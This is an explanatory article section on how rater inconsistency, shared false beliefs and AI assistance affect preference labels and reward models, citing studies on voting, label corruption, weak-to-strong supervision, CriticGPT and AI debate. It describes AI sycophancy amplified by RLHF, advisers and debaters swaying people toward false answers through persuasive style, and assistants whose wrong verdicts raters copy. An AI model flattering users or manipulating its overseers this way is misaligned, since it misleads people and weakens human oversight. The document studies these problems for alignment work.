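*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes a study that sorted television shows by how violent they were. The researchers focused on getting their raters to agree and succeeded, but the resulting categories grouped *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a comedy show, with the action crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds and clear instructions, but warn that overly rigid rules can stop raters from using what they already understand.

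Examples can also spread an unintended rule. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) examined datasets whose questions came from crowd workers. On average, 60.5% of the workers' questions repeated patterns from the examples in their instructions. When the researchers collected questions for two of the datasets without showing examples, the most common pattern became much rarer. These workers wrote questions and did not rate answers, but raters could pick up accidental patterns the same way. If the good answer in every training example is the longer one, raters may learn to reward length.

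A hypothetical training session shows how misleading the usual statistics could then be. Before the session, each rater's usual choice is correct on 80% of pairs, the raters' mistaken beliefs are unrelated, and each rater has a flip rate of 10%. The session teaches everyone to choose the answer with more citations, which is correct on only 70% of pairs. The rule is easy to apply, so the flip rate falls to 4%.

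| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-rater agreement | 62% | 92% |
| Retest agreement | 82% | 92% |
| Accuracy | 74% | 68% |

Both kinds of agreement improve while the labels get worse. Items with known answers would reveal the problem, but only if those answers come from someone who checked the facts rather than applying the same guidelines. The test should also include plenty of pairs where the cue raters were taught points to the wrong answer. If the raters' earlier mistakes were unrelated to citations, their accuracy on those pairs would fall from 74% to 4%.

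## Combining labels and training reward models on them

Developers can also reduce errors without changing the raters, either by asking several people about each item and taking a vote, or by training a reward model on so many labels that individual mistakes have little effect. Both methods remove much of the error that comes from inconsistency, but neither removes errors that most raters share.

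### What a majority vote removes

Suppose raters judge 1,000 requests as safe or unsafe. Every rater's usual verdict is right on 900 of them and wrong on the other 100, perhaps because the danger in those 100 depends on chemistry that no rater knows. Each rater also has a flip rate of 20%, and the flips are independent.

A single rater is wrong when she flips on one of the 900 requests, or when she fails to flip on one of the 100. Her error rate is $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 26\%$. A majority of five departs from the usual verdict only if at least three of them flip, which has probability

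$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{5-k} \approx 0.058$$

The error rate of the majority is therefore $0.9 \times 0.058 + 0.1 \times 0.942 \approx 14.6\%$.

| Raters per request | Wrong, where the usual verdict is right | Wrong, where the usual verdict is wrong | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 26% |
| 3 | 10% | 90% | 18.3% |
| 5 | 6% | 94% | 14.6% |
| 11 | 1% | 99% | 10.9% |
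| Unlimited | 0% | 100% | 10% |

Voting makes the verdicts on the 100 hard requests worse. A single rater gets about 20 of them right by accident, but a panel of five gets only about six. Keeping only unanimous verdicts doesn't help either. All five raters agree on about a third of the requests, and they are wrong on 10% of those.

A vote can still correct a false belief if only a minority holds it. If 40% of raters are mistaken about a request, a randomly chosen rater has a 56% chance of giving the right verdict, so a large panel will almost always be right. If 60% are mistaken, the chance falls to 44%, and a large panel will almost always be wrong.

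### One label per item

A reward model can average out slips even if each pair of answers has only one label. Suppose 1,000 different pairs each contain one answer that recommends a dangerous combination of drugs, and raters like Ben label each pair once. About 200 labels will favor the dangerous answer, but those 200 pairs have nothing else in common. A preference for the safe answer is the pattern that best fits all 1,000 labels. A reward model that learns this pattern will score the safe answer higher even in the pairs that the raters got wrong.

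If raters like Ana had instead mislabeled 200 pairs because the dangerous answer sounded confident, an answer's tone would predict which labels were wrong. The reward model could then learn to score a dangerous answer above a safe one when the dangerous one sounds confident.

The formulas that outperformed the judges they copied worked in a similar way. Psychologists call replacing a person with such a formula bootstrapping, a term unrelated to the statistical resampling method of the same name. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg reported that formulas fitted to clinicians' diagnoses from personality tests were generally a little more accurate than the clinicians. The formulas contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, but they applied the same weights to every patient.

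In the lens model equation, the formula's achievement is $G R_e$, so its lead over the person is

$$\Delta = G R_e - r_a = G R_e(1-R_s) - C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

The formula's consistency improves its accuracy, but omitting any valid information outside the weighted cues reduces it. If $G$, $R_e$ and $R_s$ are all 0.8, the person does better than the formula only if $C$ is above 0.36.

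Kaufmann and Wittmann computed this lead for 52 tasks from 35 studies, which covered 532 experts and 578 novices. People received no feedback in any of the tasks. The lead averaged 0.07 overall, 0.03 for experts and 0.12 for novices. A few very large values raise the average, and the median is only about 0.04. In Goldberg's later study, for example, 43 bank loan officers predicted which companies would go bankrupt, and the formulas led by 0.03. Kaufmann and Wittmann report that the formula was more accurate in 42 tasks, but in their task-by-task figures it was more accurate in 35, tied in 6 and less accurate in 11.

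People outperformed their formulas by the most when ten clinicians and five students estimated IQ from Rorschach scores, with achievement 0.14 to 0.19 higher than the formulas'. People also did better at predicting the success of life insurance salesmen (by 0.08) and at detecting lies from polygraph records (by 0.06). As long as $G$ is not negative, a person can beat her own formula only if $C$ is above zero, so these judges probably used something that the weighted sum missed. But the IQ study had only 30 profiles and ten cues, so chance may explain part of the gap. In four forecasts of temperature and rainfall, the forecasters and their formulas did equally well, because the forecasters were already so consistent that a formula could add little.

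Like these older formulas, a reward model applies one scoring rule to every answer. But it uses the whole text instead of a short list of cues, so it can learn much of what they missed. For the same reason, it can also learn the raters' mistakes in more detail.

### What flips do to the scores

Suppose raters would prefer an answer with probability $p$ if they never slipped, and each label then flips with probability $e$, whatever the answers contain. The probability that a label favors the answer becomes

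$$p' = (1-e)p + e(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If $e$ is below one half, $p'$ is above one half whenever $p$ is, so the better answer still gets the higher score, but by a smaller margin. In the Bradley-Terry model, a preference of 90% corresponds to a score gap of 2.2. A flip rate of 20% reduces the preference to 74% and the gap to 1.0.

Estimating a smaller gap with the same relative precision takes more labels. For fairly close comparisons, the number of labels needed grows by a factor of about $1/(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the flip rate. This factor is 1.6 for a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 for 20% and 25 for 40%.

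Some training methods give a stronger guarantee. A loss function $\ell(z)$ sets the penalty for a score gap of $z$ in favor of the chosen answer. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) considers losses for which $\ell(z) + \ell(-z)$ is always the same constant, $K$. With random flips, the expected penalty is

$$(1-e)\,\ell(z) + e\,\ell(-z) = (1-2e)\,\ell(z) + eK$$

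The scores that minimize the penalty on clean labels also minimize it on flipped ones. The usual Bradley-Terry loss does not have this property.

The guarantee fails if flips depend on the content, and in practice they probably do. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. Suppose raters flip on 5% of short answers but 40% of long ones, because they skim the long ones. The reward model would still score the correct answer higher in both cases, but the same false claim would lower a short answer's score by 2.9 points and a long one's by only 0.4.

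### Experiments with corrupted labels

Several researchers have damaged preference labels on purpose and measured the effect on the trained model. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to half of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, the older set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and trained reward models of two sizes on the resulting data.

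The average gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank steadily as more labels were wrong, halving at about 16% wrong labels for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one. Accuracy on the test pairs changed much less, falling by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped. A developer who checked only accuracy would probably not notice the damage.

The order of the answers was less stable than the simple formula suggests. With 30% of labels swapped, the smaller model reversed its preference on about 20% of test pairs, compared with a model trained on the original labels. The correlation between its scores and answer length also rose from 0.16 to 0.29. The labels contained less evidence about quality, and the model seems to have relied more on length, which was easy to learn. Inconsistent raters may therefore produce a reward model with a systematic bias, even if their errors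 are random.

Wu also swapped 30% of the labels by gap size. Swapping labels on the pairs with the largest gaps did limited damage, but swapping them on the pairs with the smallest gaps almost destroyed the signal. Wu connects this to raters' uncertainty about close calls. However, a rater who is unsure about a close pair chooses each answer about half the time, while Wu reversed all of these labels, so the test resembles a shared false belief about close pairs more than inconsistency.

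*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some labels with random ones, many of which would still have been right by chance. The average score on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better answer, was 0.80 with 25% of labels randomized, 0.72 with 75%, and 0.53 with all of them. With 75% randomized, the score fell most on difficult chat comparisons, to 0.55, but was still 0.74 on safety comparisons.

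A systematic shift in the ratings had almost no effect in the same experiments. Systematic errors can still be the more dangerous kind, but that depends on whether they change which answer wins. A rater who favors confident answers can change the winner, while one who calls every difference one step larger than it is only exaggerates her preferences.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied an error that does change the winner, a preference for answers that agree with a user's false belief. They added such biases to preference data in several ways and found that the resulting difference in reward predicted whether training made models more or less sycophantic. In their analysis, the effect also depends on the original model, because training has few such answers to reinforce if that model almost never agrees with the false belief. In the warfarin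 example, training raised the share of false answers from 10% to about 86%. If the original model gave the false answer once in 1,000 times, the same training would raise the share to about 5%.

Developers can counteract a shared error if they know which feature of an answer causes it. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* proposes adding artificial training pairs in which the answer with the misleading feature is labeled as worse. This method cannot help with a false belief that nobody has noticed.

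### Students that outperform their teachers

In an older experiment, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) compared random and systematic errors directly. They had small language models, instead of people, label data for much larger models to imitate a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The larger models usually became more accurate than the smaller models that had labeled their training data. Burns and colleagues measured how much each large model closed the gap between the small model's accuracy and the accuracy the large model reached with correct labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap with labels from a GPT-2-level model. When predicting human preferences between ChatGPT answers, large models usually closed only about 10% of it.

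In an appendix, they varied the errors in the labels while keeping the labels' accuracy the same. They trained simple classifiers on features that a language model had extracted from science questions.

| Source of wrong labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| A teacher that used only some of the student's features | Little better than the teacher |
| Random flips of correct labels | Much more accurate than its labels |
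| Random flips added to the teacher's labels | About as accurate as the teacher without the flips |

The last row resembles the example of the 1,000 requests. The student removed the random part of the error and kept the part it could reproduce.

A language model may also avoid copying some of its teachers' errors because it has already learned something about the subject. Burns and colleagues found that larger student models copied their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller ones did. A reward model that learned about warfarin from its original training text might likewise avoid copying some of Ana's mistaken labels. Goldberg's formulas contained no such prior information. Burns and colleagues warn, however, that future models may be very good at imitating people and so could reproduce human errors more faithfully.

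Two groups of raters can therefore be equally accurate but produce reward models that differ in accuracy. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a version of this for a class of linear models. In one example, two sets of teachers both have an average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The difference depends on whether the student can represent the teachers' largest errors.

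### Giving raters different weights

A simple vote counts every rater equally. Statistical methods can give more weight to raters who seem reliable, but these methods do not all measure the same thing.

The method that Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 treats the correct label of each item as unknown. It starts with a guess, such as the majority vote, and estimates each rater's error rates by comparing her labels with that guess. It then recalculates the probable labels with more weight on the more accurate raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. For two equally common labels, a rater with accuracy $a$ on both gets a weight of $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$. One rater with 90% accuracy (a weight of 2.2) outweighs five with 60% accuracy (0.4 each).

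The method needs several raters per item, but nobody has to label the same item twice. It assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Suppose three raters like Ana and two like Carla, the pharmacist, judge the 100 pairs of medical answers from the earlier example. Starting from the majority vote, the method would estimate Ana's accuracy at 100% and Carla's at 80%, when Ana's is actually 80% and Carla's is 100%. Li and Cai prove that comparing the teachers' labels cannot reveal an error that all the teachers share, even with unlimited data.

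A reward model can include a noise term for each rater. If $\beta_a$ is the term for rater $a$, the Bradley-Terry probability becomes

$$P_a(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta_a\,[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]\big)$$

A rater with a high $\beta_a$ follows the common score closely, and one with a $\beta_a$ of zero chooses at random. Estimating $\beta_a$ takes many labels per rater but only one label per pair. A low $\beta_a$ can mean that a rater is careless or that she consistently applies a different standard. Carla would again look unreliable among raters like Ana.

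Disagreement deconvolution, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2021, tries to separate these two explanations. It estimates how often people depart from their own stable labels, and uses this to work out how opinion would divide without those slips. A simplified calculation shows why the estimate matters. If a share $f$ of raters call a comment toxic and everyone has a flip rate of $e$, the share whose usual label is "toxic" is

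$$s = \frac{f-e}{1-2e}$$

If 30% of labelers call the comment toxic and the flip rate is 10%, about 25% actually hold that view. If the flip rate is 30%, none of them do. Measuring the flip rate directly requires repeated labels from the same people. Without them, the method must rely on further assumptions.

| Method | What it estimates | Labels it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid-Skene | Each rater's error rates and each item's probable label | Several raters per item |
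| Rater-specific noise | How closely each rater follows the common score | Many labels per rater |
| Disagreement deconvolution | Raters' stable views, without their slips | Repeated labels, or assumptions that replace them |

None of the three can tell whether a stable view that most raters share is correct.

### Better noise models or fewer labels

Researchers disagree about what to do with unstable labels. Some think a sufficiently rich statistical model can account for them. The model could have separate terms for raters and items, or estimate how likely each label is to be wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates the probability that a label is flipped, meaning that the wrong answer is marked as preferred, based on the content of the two answers.

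Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but argue that they don't distinguish raters who have no opinion from raters who form one on the spot. They want developers to test for both cases before training, exclude or downweight responses from raters who have no opinion, and rewrite questions that produce unstable responses.

The two positions differ little in practice when answers are purely random. If a noise model correctly estimates that a label is a coin toss, it gives the label no weight, which has the same effect as removing it. The positions differ more when answers depend on something like wording or presentation order, because a noise model can correct for this only if it includes that feature and the data vary enough to estimate its effect.

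Neither approach deals with Ana's belief, because she would pass every test of stability. *When Human Preferences Flip* assumes that noise usually comes from external factors rather than errors in the human decision itself, so it would treat a false belief that most raters share as what people really want.

Asking raters to explain their choices may not identify unstable preferences either. Wu had 50 people choose between AI answers and justify some of their choices. In 200 cases, the next page presented the answer they had rejected as their choice. Participants pointed out the switch in only 9% of these cases. Some may have noticed and said nothing, but many justified the answer they had rejected by praising its content.

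The case for filtering depends on whether it improves the trained model. Ghafouri and colleagues report that excluding inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of harm verdicts, a figure with the problems described earlier, but they leave open whether this would produce a better reward model. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found in simulations that noisier comparisons led to worse reward models, and suggests removing ambiguous pairs. But this result does not prove that developers can find and remove the right labels in real data.

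Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, applied 13 cleaning methods to four preference datasets, trained a language model on each cleaned version, and scored each model's answers with a separate reward model. Only one method raised the average score on all four datasets. It removed a pair when most of six existing reward models disagreed with the pair's label. On HelpSteer2, one of the datasets with human ratings, eight of the 13 methods did worse than no cleaning.

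Removing suspect pairs generally worked better than reversing their labels. Yeh and Li examined 50 of the pairs that the best method had flagged in HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a plain greeting or a vague question. Reversing the label doesn't help if neither answer is worth preferring. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that some of their most unstable ratings involved greetings.

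These results support removing some items, but they provide little evidence about removing inconsistent raters, because none of the 13 methods measured whether people repeated their labels. The test may also favor the winning method, since the reward model used to score the answers could have similar biases to the six used to select the data. A vote among reward models could remove Carla's correct labels for the same reason that a vote among raters would overrule them.

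A better experiment would show every rater a sample of items more than once to measure consistency, then train three reward models. The first would use all the labels, the second would leave out the least consistent raters, and the third would leave out the same number of raters at random. Experts would supply the correct answers for testing the models. The third model is needed for comparison because removing any raters reduces the amount of data and changes the mix of people.

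### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a developer can afford 10,000 ordinary labels, and an expert's label costs five times as much. Every rater has a flip rate of 20%. The ordinary raters' usual verdict is wrong on 10% of items, as in the first example, and the experts' is wrong on 2%.

| Use of the budget | Wrong labels or verdicts | What would remain if all random error averaged out |
|---|---|---|
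| One ordinary rater for each of 10,000 items | 26% | 10% |
| Five ordinary raters for each of 2,000 items | 14.6% | 10% |
| One expert for each of 2,000 items | 21.2% | 2% |

If the developer needs a reliable verdict on each item, for example in a test set, five ordinary raters are the best of these options. A reward model, however, can combine evidence from similar items. If the same kind of mistake recurs in 25 pairs and experts label each pair once, the chance that most of those labels are wrong is less than 1 in 1,000. The experts' remaining inconsistency would then matter little, while the ordinary raters' false beliefs would still affect their labels. Experts lose this advantage if the 2,000 items are too varied for the same kinds of mistake to recur.

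With the same raters, spreading labels over more items usually trains a better reward model than collecting several labels per item. Suppose a developer wants to estimate how often people prefer answers with citations. The true rate averages 60% but varies between pairs of answers, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The standard error of the developer's estimate is about 0.5 points with 10,000 pairs labeled once, and 0.8 points with 2,000 pairs labeled five times. Both samples have 10,000 labels, but the second contains fewer kinds of answers.

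Asking the same rater again is a poor way to improve a label, because a second person might also correct a mistaken belief that only the first one holds. Repeats are useful mainly for measuring the flip rate. The earlier design, with 400 repeats and 200 items checked by experts, would use 1,400 of the 10,000 units. Li and Cai's results suggest that even a small set of correct labels can help a lot. In their linear setting, the number of correct labels needed to choose weights for several teachers depends on how many differences between the resulting students remain unresolved, not on the size of the student model.

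If the repeats reveal a high flip rate, the developer can buy more labels or improve working conditions. Cutting the flip rate from 20% to 10% would help about as much as collecting 78% more labels. If the experts find that most raters are wrong about one subject, such as drug interactions, the developer can send those items to pharmacists and leave the rest with ordinary raters.

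## Giving raters AI assistance

A developer who can't afford a pharmacist for every question about drugs could give Ana an AI assistant instead. An assistant could make a rater's labels more accurate in four ways. It could show Ana a page from a drug reference that she wouldn't have found, which raises predictability ($R_e$). It could point out that a confident tone is a poor guide to medical accuracy, which raises her knowledge ($G$). It could highlight the sentence about warfarin so that a tired rater like Ben reads it every time, which raises consistency ($R_s$). Or it could display a verdict, which the rater could copy.

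The lens model equation doesn't distinguish copying from good judgment, because it treats an assistant's verdict as one more cue. Suppose half of all responses are harmful and the assistant correctly judges 90% of the harmful ones and 90% of the harmless ones, so its verdicts correlate 0.8 with the truth. If the verdict is the only cue the researcher includes, a rater who always copies it gets a $G$ of 1, an $R_s$ of 1 and an achievement of 0.8, even if she knows nothing about the subject. The researcher can detect copying only on items where the assistant is wrong.

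### AI critiques of code in 2024

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports an early detailed test on real training data. The test is now mainly of historical interest because its models are several generations old. The researchers trained CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that reviews code by quoting lines from a program and commenting on what is wrong with them.

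The researchers needed programs with known bugs. For one set, contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and recorded what each bug was. They tried to pick bugs that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The other set contained natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced and a rater had already caught. Contractors then compared several critiques of the same program. They could see a description of the known bug but not who had written each critique.

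The human reviewers came from the pool that labeled ChatGPT's training data. They had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. Contractors preferred AI critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs and 63% for natural ones.

In the combined condition, a reviewer started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit, delete or add to them. Reviewers often kept or deleted comments, and less often added them. The combined reviews were much more complete than those by people alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, though people working alone produced the fewest. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include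 a false one.

McAleese and colleagues attribute the human reviewers' poor results mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in knowledge, for example about particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. Short reviews suggest limited attention or effort, which a critic can compensate for without teaching the reviewers anything. The study did not measure whether reviewers repeated their own verdicts, so it can't separate the benefit of compensating for limited attention or effort from the benefit of better knowledge. The deletions show that reviewers weren't copying everything.

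The researchers also ran CriticGPT on training answers that a rater had called "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor who read the critique marked the answer down substantially in 24% of cases. A second contractor who rated "flawless" answers without a critique did so in only 6% of cases. These rates are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. If it flagged a quarter of all answers, including every answer that a second rater would have marked down anyway, unaided raters would also have marked down 24% of the flagged answers. A fairer test would compare ratings of the flagged answers with and without the critique.

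McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on the assisted labels. They warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones, which could make training worse if they are consistent.

### Accuracy when the AI is wrong

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) examined which parts of an AI assistant's output help raters and which mislead them. They had people check 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini models. The assistant splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. Its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of unaided raters.

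Ten groups, averaging 72 raters each, then judged these difficult sentences. One group had no help, and the others each saw the assistant's output in a different form. Only search results with selected quotations improved accuracy significantly, from about 69% to 73%. When the assistant's verdict, which these raters did not see, was right, the quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without, a difference that could easily be chance. (These split figures imply an unaided average nearer 67% than 69%.)

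Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdicts were 84% to 86% accurate when the assistant was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. The two effects roughly canceled out, so verdicts would seem to make little difference if only overall accuracy were reported.

Raters who saw only quotations had no verdict to copy, so copying can't explain their improvement, but any of the other three explanations could. Unaided raters were also allowed to search the web, so the quotations may have shown people pages they would have missed, or may just have spared them a search they would have done carefully for some sentences and hastily for others. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations.

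If raters handle the 280 difficult sentences and the AI handles the rest, total accuracy is 89.3% with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who see quotations. Some of that rise may reflect experience, because the second figure comes from a later round that was open to people from the earlier ones. By a third round, unaided individual raters were right 82.7% of the time on the full set, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer helped significantly, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores made raters less accurate.

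Two related studies found a similar imbalance on other tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026), people saw the two answers GPT-5-mini rated most likely, with explanations, on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. They got 8 more questions right out of the 46 the model answered correctly, but only 4 more out of the 76 it answered wrongly.

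The larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* by Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), had 416 people judge 3,957 items from eight datasets. For some items they judged whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe, and for others whether a model was lying. In one kind of help, raters saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model. In the other, Gemini divided the task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about. The table gives the accuracy of the most common answer among three raters.

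| Help | All items | Items the AI got right | Items the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | up 7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | up 11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Overall accuracy hardly moved, but people corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. They also judged fewer of the detailed unsafe plans correctly, 81.2% and 84.9% with the two kinds of help compared with 89.7% without help. This looks like copying, but the evidence is weaker than that from a randomized experiment because Shi and colleagues could not establish that people were assigned to the conditions at random. The AI answers in the comparison were also not always the ones raters saw. On two datasets, for example, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they assisted.

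### Judging after a debate

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. Researchers hope each system will expose the other's false claims. They usually compare debate with a single AI adviser, which they assign to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after three rounds of exchange with GPT-4o, during which they could ask questions. The exchange was either a debate or a session with a single adviser. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and went from 61.4% to 60.0% after single-adviser sessions.

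The adviser's average combines two large, opposite effects. In the paper's breakdown, accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser argued for the truth and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the falsehood. Of the people who started with the right answer and had an adviser argue against it, only 49% kept that answer.

The advantage of debate therefore depends on how often a single adviser would be wrong. If people reacted in the same way to a more reliable adviser, that adviser would match the debates once it was right about 70% of the time, and one that was right 90% of the time would bring people's accuracy to 79%. Debate is most useful when nobody knows how reliable the adviser is, which is the normal situation for a developer trying to find out whether a model can be trusted.

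Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a similar experiment on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. Their human experiments involved 507 people. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but did not improve with a single adviser (51.3% before, 48.8% after). But the debate group started below 50%, so its accuracy would also have risen if people had just become doubtful and guessed. The percentages imply that this group had about 90 people, so the 95% interval for its final accuracy is roughly 47% to 68%.

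Another group in the same study provides a closer test of knowledge. These people read a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim on the same subject. They should have done well if the debate had taught them something general, but not if it had only given them a good argument about the first claim. They were right 58.4% of the time, with an interval from 49% to 67%, which is compatible with either real learning or none.

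Carro and colleagues also combined the verdicts of several people after debates. The majority was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 61.3% for individuals in the same data, so voting added little. Discussion among the judges didn't add much either.

Debaters can also win votes by means other than evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues found that persuasive styles moved 369 people's verdicts by an average of 8.6 points toward the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong.

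### Agreement through a shared assistant

When raters see the same suggestions, they may agree more simply because they all move toward the assistant's answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 raters assigned themes to quotations from community conversations. Some raters saw labels suggested by a language model, and others worked without help. A theme became the group's label if at least three of five raters chose it. These group labels matched the model's labels more closely when the raters had seen its suggestions. Raters with suggestions felt more confident but did not work faster.

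The task had several plausible answers, so the closer match doesn't show whether the labels got better or worse. It does make the labels poorly suited to evaluating the model that suggested them. When Schroeder and colleagues scored the models against labels from assisted raters, the models' measured performance rose significantly, partly because the raters had adopted the models' answers.

*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) describes a similar comparison in video labeling. With AI suggestions, a measure of agreement between raters rose from 0.62 to 0.67, while their match with the consensus of all raters barely changed. The paper treats the increase as ambiguous, because raters may have become more consistent in placing the boundaries between video segments, or they may have converged on the AI's interpretation of the events. The match with the consensus can't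 show which happened, because each rater's labels were part of that consensus.

### A test for what the help improves

To separate the four effects, a developer could take 400 items with verified answers and split them in half. Some raters judge the first half with the assistant's help and the second half alone, and others do the reverse. A few weeks later, everyone judges the same items again under the same conditions. Every item then has repeated labels with and without help, and nobody judges an item alone after seeing the assistant's comments on it. Afterward, all raters judge new items without help. A separate group that never gets help shows how much people improve through practice alone.

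The table gives invented results for raters who start with a flip rate of 20% and whose usual label is right on 90% of items. The assistant is also right on 90% of items. For simplicity, practice has no effect.

| What the help does | Retest agreement | Accuracy | Accuracy where help is right | Accuracy where help is wrong | Later accuracy without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 68% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 74% |
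| Steadies attention | 92% | 87% | 87% | 87% | 74% |
| Reveals information | 68% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 74% |
| Corrects the weighing of cues | 68% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Replaces the rater's judgment | 92% | 87% | 96% | 4% | 74% |

Raters who pay steadier attention and raters who copy the AI's help reach the same accuracy and the same retest agreement. Only the 40 items with wrong help distinguish them. Raters who gain information from the help and raters who learn to weigh the cues better also look alike while the help is on the screen. When it is removed, only those who learned to weigh the cues better keep their gain.

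Real results will be mixtures, and a simple model helps to read them. Suppose that on a two-choice task a rater adopts the assistant's answer on a share $c$ of items and otherwise judges for herself with accuracy $a'$. If the items with right and wrong help are equally difficult, then

$$c = a_{\text{right}} - a_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad a' = \frac{a_{\text{wrong}}}{1-c}$$

where $a_{\text{right}}$ and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ are her accuracy with right and wrong help. The single-adviser sessions in Rahman and colleagues' experiment suit the model because the adviser's side was random. With 84% and 37%, $c$ is about 0.47 and $a'$ about 0.70. So the adviser in effect decided nearly half the verdicts, and on the rest people did about as well as they did after a debate. The model can't say whether people deferred to the adviser or were honestly persuaded by a bad argument. In both cases the label follows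 the adviser.

The comparison needs the same number of labels per item in every condition. On one dataset, Shi and colleagues at first had about seven unaided labels per item but only about three AI-assisted ones. The unaided group looked better only because a vote among seven people removes more inconsistency than a vote among three.

Wrong help should also be about as common in the test as in real work. If the assistant is wrong half the time in the test, raters may learn to distrust it, and the test will understate how often they copy it in real work. Since wrong help will usually be rare, the developer may need more than 400 items to measure partial copying.

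### Ways to reduce copying

Withholding the assistant's verdict has the best evidence behind it. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, showing raters quotations without a verdict helped them when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Showing two opposing cases side by side also avoided harm but produced no benefit. That version had twice as much text as the next longest, and some raters may have ignored it.

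In Shi and colleagues' study, raters who picked from a list of Sonnet's suggestions rarely corrected its mistakes, even though the list was shuffled and the model's confidence was hidden. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but the right answer was on the list, these raters chose the right answer only 11% of the time in a lie-detection task and 16% of the time in a task about which response a user had preferred.

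Another approach is to have people commit to an answer before they see any help. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. It doesn't solve the problem completely. Rahman and colleagues' participants all recorded a first answer, and a misleading adviser still persuaded half of those who were right at first to abandon their answer. A developer can also store the first answer as an independent label and count how often help changes a right answer to a wrong one.

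Paying for accuracy may help less than expected. In *Bias in the Loop*, a 2025 study of people who corrected AI-generated labels, bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. People in the study who viewed AI more favorably left more of its errors uncorrected.

### When people can't check the answer alone

The case for AI assistance is strongest when raters judge poorly without it, as did those who approved programs after trying a few easy inputs. If a critic points to an input that makes a program fail, the rater can run it herself rather than trust the critic. She can check quotations in the same way, provided she can open the source.

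Breaking a task into smaller parts is another way to make it checkable. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini divide questions into an average of about nine subtasks and pass the ones it was unsure about to people. On the questions where the model was least confident, accuracy rose by 25 points for long reading passages and 10 points for questions that required a web search. It did not rise on three deception datasets. When asked to break down a conversation in which an AI might be deceiving someone, the model produced subtasks only about the topic, such as gardening advice, so people never assessed whether the AI was behaving suspiciously.

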